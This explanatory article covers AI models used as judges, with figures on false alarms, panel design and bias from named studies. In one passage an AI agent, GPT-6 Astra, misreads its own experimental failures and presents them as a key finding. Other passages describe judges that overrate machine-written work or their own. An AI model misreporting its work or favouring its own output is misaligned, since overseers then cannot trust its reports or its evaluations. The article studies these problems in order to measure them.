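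Five models checked restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Each recommendation had a correct version and a faulty one that broke one of the user's requirements, and its customer reviews always included one that exposed the error. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and changed only the record of the assistant's work. The longest record included a claim that the assistant had rechecked the requirement that the faulty version broke.

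| Record supplied | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed steps and a claim of rechecking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The records made the checkers more likely to find fault with correct work, but did not lead them to accept bad work. The fall in the threshold is clear, but the d′ figures are less certain. The checkers caught almost every error in all four conditions, so the estimate for "no record" depends on about four missed errors in 285 judgements. The result might also differ if the evidence against a bad recommendation were harder to find.

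In the condition shown in the table, the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and the judges cited this problem in about 60% of false alarms. Adding the name to each review eliminated that complaint. With the longest record, it cut false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B. Even with the name, longer records made those two models and MiniMax M2.5 reject more correct work, often because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement. Results for two versions of Claude Opus changed little.

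A user could not have used Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence scores to filter out its false alarms. The scores averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations were faulty, the detailed record would be worth including only if a missed error were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% were faulty, and the rates of missed errors and false alarms stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

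### When false alarms outnumber faults

When faults are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because it applies to all the sound work. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty, and catches 90% of the faulty items but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 9 faulty items and about 50 sound ones.

- True flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False flags: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50

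Someone who investigates all 59 flags will find a real fault in only about 15% of them. In general, if p is the share of items that are faulty, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The next table moves the same judge's threshold while keeping its d′ at about 2.9.

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
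|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 9.8 | 189 | 5% |
| As above | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| More lenient | 7 | 8 | 46% |
| More lenient still | 5 | 2 | 75% |

The strictest setting finds less than one more fault than the original but adds about 140 false alarms, enough to overwhelm a small team reviewing school worksheets.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 evaluators used at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools help teachers plan lessons and students write. Each evaluator is a model judge that looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's safety or giving away too much of an answer. Over six months they reported 140,000 failures, and a second model that re-examined these reports did not confirm 94% of them. In another incident, an upgrade to one judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although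 the products had not become less accurate.

The team then had each of the 21 evaluators read 2,482 invented cases. The evaluators raised 4,002 flags, only 24 of which identified a real failure. The false-alarm rate was about 7.6%, not far above the 5% in the example, but real failures were much rarer here. Two evaluators raised about 61% of the flags. One looked for shallow reasoning and flagged more than half of the cases, and the other looked for writing habits typical of AI.

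MagicSchool made the evaluators more lenient in three ways. It rewrote many of the rubrics so that a response failed only if the fault was unambiguous, ran through the whole response, or was evident from the response as a whole rather than from one checklist item. It chose the model separately for each evaluator. For most evaluators, it also ran the same judge up to five times and flagged a response only if every run failed it.

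The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Moving the threshold alone would have lost some correct flags, so the increase suggests that the evaluators also became better at recognising failures. But the team checked the two sets of flags in different ways and had used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings. It also changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the repeated runs contributed. In Mahmud's circuit reviews, five runs of the same judge gave identical verdicts on 93 to 94% of designs, which explains why majority voting didn't help there.

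As a safeguard, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures. The new evaluators caught all of them, while the old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the type of failure. These examples were deliberately obvious, so the test doesn't show how many moderate failures the more lenient evaluators miss. MagicSchool keeps a lower-priority record of responses that fail some runs but not all. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable because the evaluators only help staff improve the products, while a separate system alerts teachers to dangerous messages as they arrive. They say requiring every run to agree would be the wrong rule for that system.

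## Three AI reviewers score the same research papers

Running one judge several times, as MagicSchool did, can smooth out chance variation in its verdicts, but it can't show whether the judge is habitually strict or generous. Comparing its verdicts with those of other judges on the same work can show this. The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, had models from three rival companies review every paper, and the results show how much such judges can differ.

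The Agents4Science conference was an experiment in AI-led research. Each paper's first author was an AI model, which had to do a substantial share of the planning, experiments and writing. Humans could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 from 1 to 6, using the same prompt and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Human experts then scored the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

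### One prompt, three standards

| Reviewer | Average score (253 papers) | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average score was almost two points above GPT-5's, on a scale with only five points between the lowest and highest scores. Its written reviews could be generous too. It described one paper about human-like text generation as "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human reviewer complained that the paper did not fully analyse its three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. Leniency is a more exact word for Gemini's praise than sycophancy, the term Bianchi and colleagues use, because no author was asking for praise.

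The reviewers' scores did tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers. But correlation doesn't measure severity, and would be the same if Gemini had scored every paper a point lower. The organisers had calibrated the reviewers for correlation by testing them on ICLR papers with known human scores and rewriting the instructions until the two sets of scores correlated as well as possible. That could improve the ranking of papers, but it didn't make a 4 from one reviewer equivalent to a 4 from another.

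A model's severity can vary between tasks, so a developer can't measure it once and correct for it everywhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most generous reviewer here but the strictest of the fourteen judges that checked feedback on student programs. GPT-5, the harshest reviewer here, gave inflated scores to ICLR papers in the test by Fichtl and colleagues. The papers, prompts and scales all differed, and any of them could have changed how strict the models were.

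The reviewers found some real faults. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, which included conflicting claims about which gene best predicted a patient's prognosis. In another paper, one reviewer caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. The organisers used a separate program, rather than the reviewers, to check references. It searched the web for each reference and flagged at least one as possibly invented in more than half of the papers.

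### What the 79 human scores can show

Human scores exist only for the papers that the three models had together rated highest, and this selection makes the models look more generous than they were. It affects the last column of the table, where GPT-5 appears to be the best reviewer and Gemini by far the worst.

Suppose every paper deserved a 3, and chance errors spread a panel's average scores evenly between 2 and 4. Across all the papers, the panel's scores would have no bias upward or downward. But if humans read only the papers that averaged close to 4, they would conclude that the panel's scores were about a point too high, because those are the papers it overrated most.

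Something like this probably happened at Agents4Science. Bianchi and colleagues don't give the average human score for the 79 papers, but their other figures limit it to a fairly narrow range. Gemini's scores could not exceed 6 and differed from the human scores by 2.73 on average. Unless Gemini scored some papers below the human score, which would be unusual for such a generous reviewer, the human average was at most 6 − 2.73 = 3.27. It was also at least (12 − 4.73) / 3 = 2.42, because the three models' average scores for these papers add up to at least 12 and their average distances from the human scores add up to 4.73.

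The human experts therefore scored these papers at least 0.7 points below the panel's average. Some of that gap comes from the selection, and some may be real leniency, but the data can't separate the two. The selection probably worsened Gemini's figure most. With GPT-5 averaging 2.30, few papers could reach a panel average of 4.0 without a very high score from Gemini, so the 79 papers would include many that Gemini had scored especially high.

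A reviewer that gives every paper a middling score, which here would be about 3, also looks better than it is when judged by distance from the human score. Each paper had only one human reviewer, and another expert might have scored it differently.

The more serious gap is that no human expert scored the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of the good papers the panel accepted. A conference could estimate it by sending human reviewers a random sample of the papers that its AI reviewers had scored low.

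### Three ways to combine one paper's scores

Suppose a paper at the conference received 3 from GPT-5, 3 from Claude and 6 from Gemini. An organiser could take the mean of these scores or the median, which is the middle score. The organiser could also centre the scores, by subtracting each reviewer's average over all 253 papers, before taking the mean.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Combined |
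|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Centred mean | 3 − 2.30 = +0.70 | 3 − 3.0 = 0 | 6 − 4.23 = +1.77 | +0.82 |

Taking the raw mean of the three reviewers' scores reduces the effect of Gemini's higher scores but doesn't remove it. Gemini's average was 1.58 points above the average of the other two reviewers, which raises the panel's mean by a third of that, or 0.53 points. The invented paper reaches the 4.0 cutoff only because Gemini gave it a 6.

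Gemini's 6 doesn't affect the median, which would be the same if Gemini had given the paper a 3. Using the median stops one reviewer's excessive praise from raising the panel's score, but it would also discard the judgement of a reviewer that was the only one to recognise an excellent paper.

The centred mean shows that the paper scored 0.82 points above the average submission. Gemini's 6 still counts in the paper's favour, but only by the 1.77 points above Gemini's usual score. Centring wouldn't have changed the order of the papers at Agents4Science, because all three reviewers scored every paper and it would have subtracted 3.18 from each raw mean. Gemini's leniency affected how many papers reached 4.0 but didn't change their ranking.

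Centring does change the order when different reviewers read different papers, as they do at most conferences. Suppose one review of the invented paper had failed to arrive:

| Missing review | Raw mean of the other two | Centred mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | +0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | +0.35 |

The raw mean differs by 1.5 points depending on which reviewer is missing. Centring reduces the difference to about half a point, which reflects the reviewers' real disagreement about this paper.

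Neither method corrects for how widely a reviewer spreads its scores. If one reviewer gives every paper a 3 or a 4 and another uses the whole scale, the second will largely decide the ranking. Dividing each centred score by the spread of that reviewer's scores would correct for this, but it would also magnify chance variation in the scores of a reviewer that barely tells papers apart.

Centring also can't show how good a paper is in absolute terms. A centred score of +0.82 means a paper is better than most of these submissions, but if most of them are bad, it may still be bad. To set a cutoff for acceptable work, the organisers would need human scores for a sample of papers from the whole range.

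### How much three judges gain

Before the conference, in 2024, Verga and colleagues had suggested replacing a single judge with a panel of smaller, more varied models. The panel agreed more closely with people, showed less bias toward its own members' work and cost much less than the single judge, according to a summary in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026).

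Vaugrante and Hagendorff's own experiment, from October 2026, tested where the benefit of a panel comes from. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated about 500 sentences for sentiment (how positive they were) and a similar number for toxicity (how offensive they were). The researchers combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and four versions of the rating scale, which made 120 judge designs for each task.

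The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and defined a judge's bias as its average rating minus the average rating from people. The typical size of this bias was small, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. But no model was reliably the best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten models under four combinations of prompt and scale, and ninth under two others. A developer who chose a single judge from one such comparison could easily end up with a poor one.

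Vaugrante and Hagendorff then averaged the ratings of three judges at a time. The table shows how much this reduced the bias compared with a single judge.

| How the three judges differed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Different models; prompts and scales could differ too | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Different models only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Most of the benefit came from using different models. Using different scales with the same model and prompt reduced the toxicity bias by 25.2%, but mostly by diluting the effect of one bad scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges using that scale overrated toxicity, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral". Without that scale, the reduction was only 4.6%.

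The bad scale may also explain why using different models helped less with toxicity than with sentiment. If three models all use a scale that pushes their ratings up, averaging those ratings will leave most of the error.

If judges' biases were independent and followed a bell curve centred on zero, averaging k judges would divide the typical bias by √k. Two judges would reduce it by 29%, three by 42%, four by 50% and five by 55%. The best reductions observed with three judges, 37.0% and 34.6%, are not far below this ideal, so the models' biases on these tasks must have cancelled fairly well. Even with perfectly independent judges, each addition helps less than the last, which is why extra judges soon stop being worth the cost. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the second judge helped most and that judges beyond the third added little.

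These results concern bias in the average rating, which matters most to someone comparing two products or two sets of texts. They don't show that a panel rates each sentence correctly, because large errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Rating the tone of a sentence is also much easier than reviewing a paper. The human raters largely agreed about sentiment, and the models didn't have to find hidden faults.

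For ranking papers, consistency matters more than average bias. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how consistent a longer test will be, can give a rough estimate for Agents4Science. If the correlation between single reviewers is r = 0.48, the average of three should have a correlation with the average of three other, similar reviewers of

3r / (1 + 2r) = 1.44 / 1.96 ≈ 0.73

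A panel of three would therefore give a much steadier ranking than one reviewer, and a panel of five would reach about 0.82. But a steadier ranking isn't always more accurate. The formula treats everything the reviewers agree on as a sign of quality, so a prejudice they all share would make the panel look more reliable.

### A preference for AI-written papers

AI did most of the work on every paper at Agents4Science, so the conference's results could not show whether its reviewers favoured such papers over human ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (*LLM-REVal*, 2025) tested this by simulating a conference that received both kinds.

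The human-written papers were 100 submissions to ICLR. For each one, a research system built on two DeepSeek models wrote a paper from the same keywords. It searched the literature, chose an idea and designed an experiment, but to save time it predicted the results instead of running the experiment. A review system built on DeepSeek-R1 then put every paper through three reviews, a simulated author reply, revised reviews and an editor's summary. It accepted papers whose scores averaged at least 6 out of 10.

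| | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score of a pair on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The average scores differed by only 0.28 points, but this had a large effect on acceptance because so many papers scored close to 6. A reviewer can rank human-written papers reasonably well and still score AI-written ones too high. In a separate trial on 100 human-written papers, this reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, and its decisions matched the conference's about 74% of the time.

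Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and all three also favoured the AI-written papers. A panel of these models would have given the editor scores with the same preference. Centring each reviewer's scores would not have removed it, because centring subtracts the same amount from that reviewer's scores for both kinds of paper.

Higher scores would be fair if the AI-written papers were better. To check, Li and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of human- and AI-written papers on the same keywords. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 33.3%. But these pairs had the largest differences in the AI reviewer's scores, so they probably included its worst mistakes, much as the 79 papers at Agents4Science did. People might have agreed with the reviewer more often on the other 85 pairs.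 With only 15 pairs, the lead for human-written papers could also easily be due to chance. The comparison is good evidence that people didn't share the AI reviewer's strong preference in these cases, but it only weakly supports the claim that human-written papers were better in general.

A stronger reason to think the scores were too high is that the reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers, although none of them reported a real experiment. Human reviewers might have missed this too, since they usually have to trust that authors did what they describe. But a system that predicts its results instead of running experiments can make them unusually tidy, which could explain some of the preference for its papers.

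Style seems to matter too. Li and colleagues had a model reword human-written papers one paragraph at a time while keeping the content. Rewording 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain almost as large as the original score difference between human-written and AI-written papers. Some of this gain may be deserved, because clearer writing makes a paper easier to follow and check. But the research had not improved, and in this simulation a quarter of a point could decide whether a paper was accepted.

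It is less clear which features of the style the reviewers liked. The AI-written papers were shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in the human-written papers. Their shorter length partly explains the more varied vocabulary, since longer texts repeat more words.

The reviewers also tended to give lower scores to human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts, which were often there because the papers were about risks, bias or attacks on AI systems. AI-written papers on these subjects did not receive lower scores, perhaps because they described the subjects more positively. Li and colleagues also had a DeepSeek model revise the rejected papers in response to the AI reviews, then resubmitted them to the review system. Every AI-written paper had been accepted after two revisions, while 5% of the human-written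 ones were still being rejected after five, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024.

### Self-preference and a shared taste

A model may favour AI-written work for two reasons, and a panel helps with only one of them. Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own work in particular. A shared taste for machine-written text would lead it to overrate work by any model. A simple equation separates them:

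score = quality + severity + m + s

Severity is how generous the judge is to all work. The shared taste, m, applies whenever a machine wrote the work, and self-preference, s, applies only when the judge wrote it. If the author model sits on a panel of k different models, the panel's average will be too high by m + s/k, compared with equally good human work. Suppose m is 0.3 points and s is 0.6:

| Judges | Advantage over equally good human work |
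|---|---|
| The author model alone | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |
| Three models, including the author | 0.3 + 0.6/3 = 0.5 |
| Nine models, including the author | 0.3 + 0.6/9 = 0.37 |
| Any number of models, excluding the author | 0.3 |

Excluding the author model reduces the advantage more than adding six judges does. But a panel whose judges share this taste cannot reduce the advantage below 0.3, however large the panel is. Reducing it further requires human judgements, or at least a judge without the same taste.

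The results from *LLM-REVal* may reflect both self-preference and a preference shared across models. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers produced by DeepSeek models, including ideas from DeepSeek-R1 itself, so self-preference may have raised its scores. But self-preference can't easily explain why GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini favoured the same papers. This suggests the models share a preference, whether for the papers' style or for their tidy results.

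Measuring both effects requires work by several models and by people, with every model judging all of it. Many comparisons lack some of these combinations. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models mark 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer supplied. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 97% of its mistakes by approving wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all the answers, and the researchers suggest that something like self-preference may be responsible. But Gemini 3.7 Flash might have been just as lenient with answers from other models or people. Models from other companies also made most of their mistakes this way, including GLM-5.3 (87%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (79%).

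Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Any tendency of a model to overrate its own work does more harm when that work is flawed. The research group Epoch AI tested six current models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then misjudged its results and made the mistake worse by presenting these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

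If a model scored its own faulty report above a better human one, the cause could be self-preference in the narrow sense or a bias toward all machine-written work. Researchers could distinguish between these by also having the model score equally good work from a rival model. If it scored the rival's work as highly as its own, replacing it with a judge from another company would probably not remove the bias.

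## Panels of nine and thirty-two models

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are each right more often than not, and err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. People expect a large panel to beat a single judge partly because of this theorem. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, three judges cancelled much of one another's bias in average ratings. A vote on individual items is more demanding, because the judges have to make their mistakes on different items.

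### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of judges, k, each choose between two verdicts, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over every i larger than k/2. C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i judges out of k, so each term is the probability that exactly i judges are right. For three judges who are each right 70% of the time:

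- All three right: 0.7³ = 0.343
- Exactly two right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441
- Majority right: 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The last row fits the typical judge of student feedback, which caught only 25% of the invalid comments. A majority vote of nine independent judges like it would catch just 5%. When advisers do worse than chance, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

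Independence also determines how much a unanimous verdict is worth. If all k judges agree, they are right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous verdict has a 99.95% chance of being right. But independent judges should rarely be unanimous. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet two or more judges will dissent about 61% of the time. Disagreement is therefore normal in a good panel, and too little of it can be a sign that the judges share their errors, although easy items also produce agreement.

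### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often measure shared errors with φ (phi), the correlation between two judges' mistakes. If each judge is wrong on a share e of the items, and both are wrong on a share b,

φ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Here e² is the share of items that both judges would get wrong by chance. If two judges each got 30 of 100 items wrong, they would share 9 errors at φ = 0 and all 30 at φ = 1. At φ = 0.391 they would share about 17, so when one judge was wrong, the other would also be wrong 57% of the time, compared with 30% at φ = 0.

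The effective number of votes follows from how much the panel's average error varies. Count each mistake as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, the average of k judges has variance

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The kσ² comes from the judges individually, and the rest comes from their shared errors. An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

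n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges with an average φ of 0.391,

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 32 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.56 |

The formula gives the precision of an average, but the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on which items the judges get wrong together. In a hypothetical test, each judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap such as a common misconception. Within each group, the judges err independently. Their φ is then about 0.43, and nine of them are worth about two independent votes.

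| Judges | Majority right if all errors were independent | Majority right with the traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 85% | 80% |
| 9 | 96% | 80% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Adding judges eliminates the scattered errors, but on the trap items it only makes a wrong majority more certain. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, when one model answers each item repeatedly, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of items on which the model's most common answer is correct.

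A similar calculation, in which difficulty varies smoothly between items, predicts real votes well. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and took a majority. On one test, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the measured correlation. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

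### Nine models against a hundred people

The value 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on three sets of 1,000 language-inference problems. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, some people will say that "A woman is walking under an umbrella" implies "It is raining", and others will say that it does not. In the third set, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in a short story.

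Each problem had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two answers to a request.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
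| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 problems and all nine were wrong on 51. If each judge had made errors at random at its published rate, the expected counts would be about 29 and zero. All nine gave the same answer to 319 problems, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time and wrong in the other 29 cases. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong in only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

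Judges can share errors simply because some problems are harder than others, so Kohli tried to remove this effect. Kohli arrived at the 94% prediction by sorting the problems into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, measuring how often each judge gave each answer in each group, and simulating independent votes at those rates 10,000 times per problem. Allowing for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%. With ten groups it explained 13.5%, and no more than about a third on any of the three inference sets. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among problems of similar difficulty, and the average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

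These controls measure what people find difficult, so a problem that is easy for people but confuses every model would still count as a shared error. It should count if the aim is to find out whether another model would catch a mistake. The 51 problems that all nine judges got wrong contain a likely example. In about half of them, the models saw a contradiction when the correct answer was something else. Contradiction was the correct answer to only 16.5% of all the problems.

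Changing the setup did not make the judges more independent. The panel was still equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options or made the answers more random. When the judges had to reason step by step, it was equivalent to 1.94 votes, and its accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and another method weights judges by their accuracy on labelled problems. These two closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for a hypothetical panel whose members err independently. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Closing the whole gap is a demanding target, because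 no way of counting votes can make the judges' errors independent.

Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each problem and estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three inference sets. By the same reasoning, nine people would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5, roughly twice as much as the nine models. The comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer. A misreading that most people share would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

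### Three ways to count 32 models

A larger panel of newer models was worth little more. In September 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten companies on the same three kinds of problem. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The study measured the panel's worth in three ways.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
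|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right and wrong answers | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Human labels that would match people's answers equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Human labels that would be equally diverse | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The top row uses Kohli's formula. The middle row asks how closely the panel's split of votes matches the split among people. Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers. The expected squared error of a single randomly chosen human label is

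1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

and for the average of m labels it is 0.54/m. If the panel divides 90%, 10% and 0%, its squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, which makes it worth 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9 human labels. The published figures apply this calculation to the average over all the problems.

A panel can score badly on this measure even if every model chooses the most popular answer. If all 32 models did so in the example, the squared error would be 0.26 and the panel would be equivalent to only 2.1 labels. The low score matters to someone who wants to know how contested a question is, but not to someone who only needs the majority's answer.

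The diversity measure gives larger numbers mainly because it squares the similarities between judges:

diversity = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average squared similarity)

If every pair among 32 judges had a similarity of 0.4, the ordinary formula would give 2.4 votes. Squaring the similarity to 0.16 would raise the result to 5.4. The real data also give a lower result without the squaring, between 2.2 and 2.9 votes. Li and colleagues then convert the result into human labels, which hardly changes it.

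Diversity therefore measures how many different ways the judges depart from human opinion, but not how large those departures are or whether they cancel out in an average. For a panel that votes, the measures based on error are more useful. Diversity may matter more to an author who reads every judge's comments, since one judge is enough to point out a fault, but that depends on how much the written criticisms overlap.

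More models of the same kind would add very little. Li and colleagues estimate that, on the middle measure, the 32 judges already provided 94 to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar judges would. They also tested a slightly different set of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. That panel was worth 1.7 effective votes, or 2.8 human labels when measured by diversity.

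### Replacing the best judges with worse ones

Choosing panel members carefully helped more than adding members. The most accurate judges often make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and looked for better panels by replacing at most two members. They found replacements that raised diversity by 25 to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for both panel sizes, on all three inference sets and the toxicity comments.

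On SNLI, for instance, a majority vote of the seven most accurate judges was correct 85.9% of the time. The best swap replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which ranked first and fourth individually, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last. The panel's accuracy rose to 87.0%, and its diversity rose from 2.8 to 4.2 human labels. The added models made more mistakes, but fewer of them coincided with the other members' mistakes, so the majority could outvote them.

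The gains in accuracy may not carry over to new work, because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items. A gain of 1.1 points is 11 problems out of 1,000, and they compared more than 6,000 possible panels of seven, some of which would do well by luck. The increases in diversity were much larger and are harder to attribute to chance. The method also needs many human labels to show which judges err together.

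Accuracy and diversity both matter in a panel of judges, so a weak judge is not useful just because it differs from the others. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. The best applicants were most likely to find jobs when employers used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did. Finding the best balance between accuracy and diversity requires testing.

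### Why models from rival companies err together

The broadest evidence on which models share errors comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Random choices would have matched 13% of the time.

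The researchers used regression to estimate how much each characteristic contributed with the others held constant. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6. On the other leaderboard, Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. When two models were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers was about 13.5 points higher than that of two average models, whether or not they came from the same company.

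The same was true of Kohli's smaller panel, where pairs from the same family had an average φ only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the closest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a φ of 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, so the mix of brands was a poor guide to how much the judges' errors differed. Kim and colleagues found a more extreme case in two older models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

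Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted errors it would have made too. It also underestimated stronger models because it marked correct answers wrong when it could not have given them itself.

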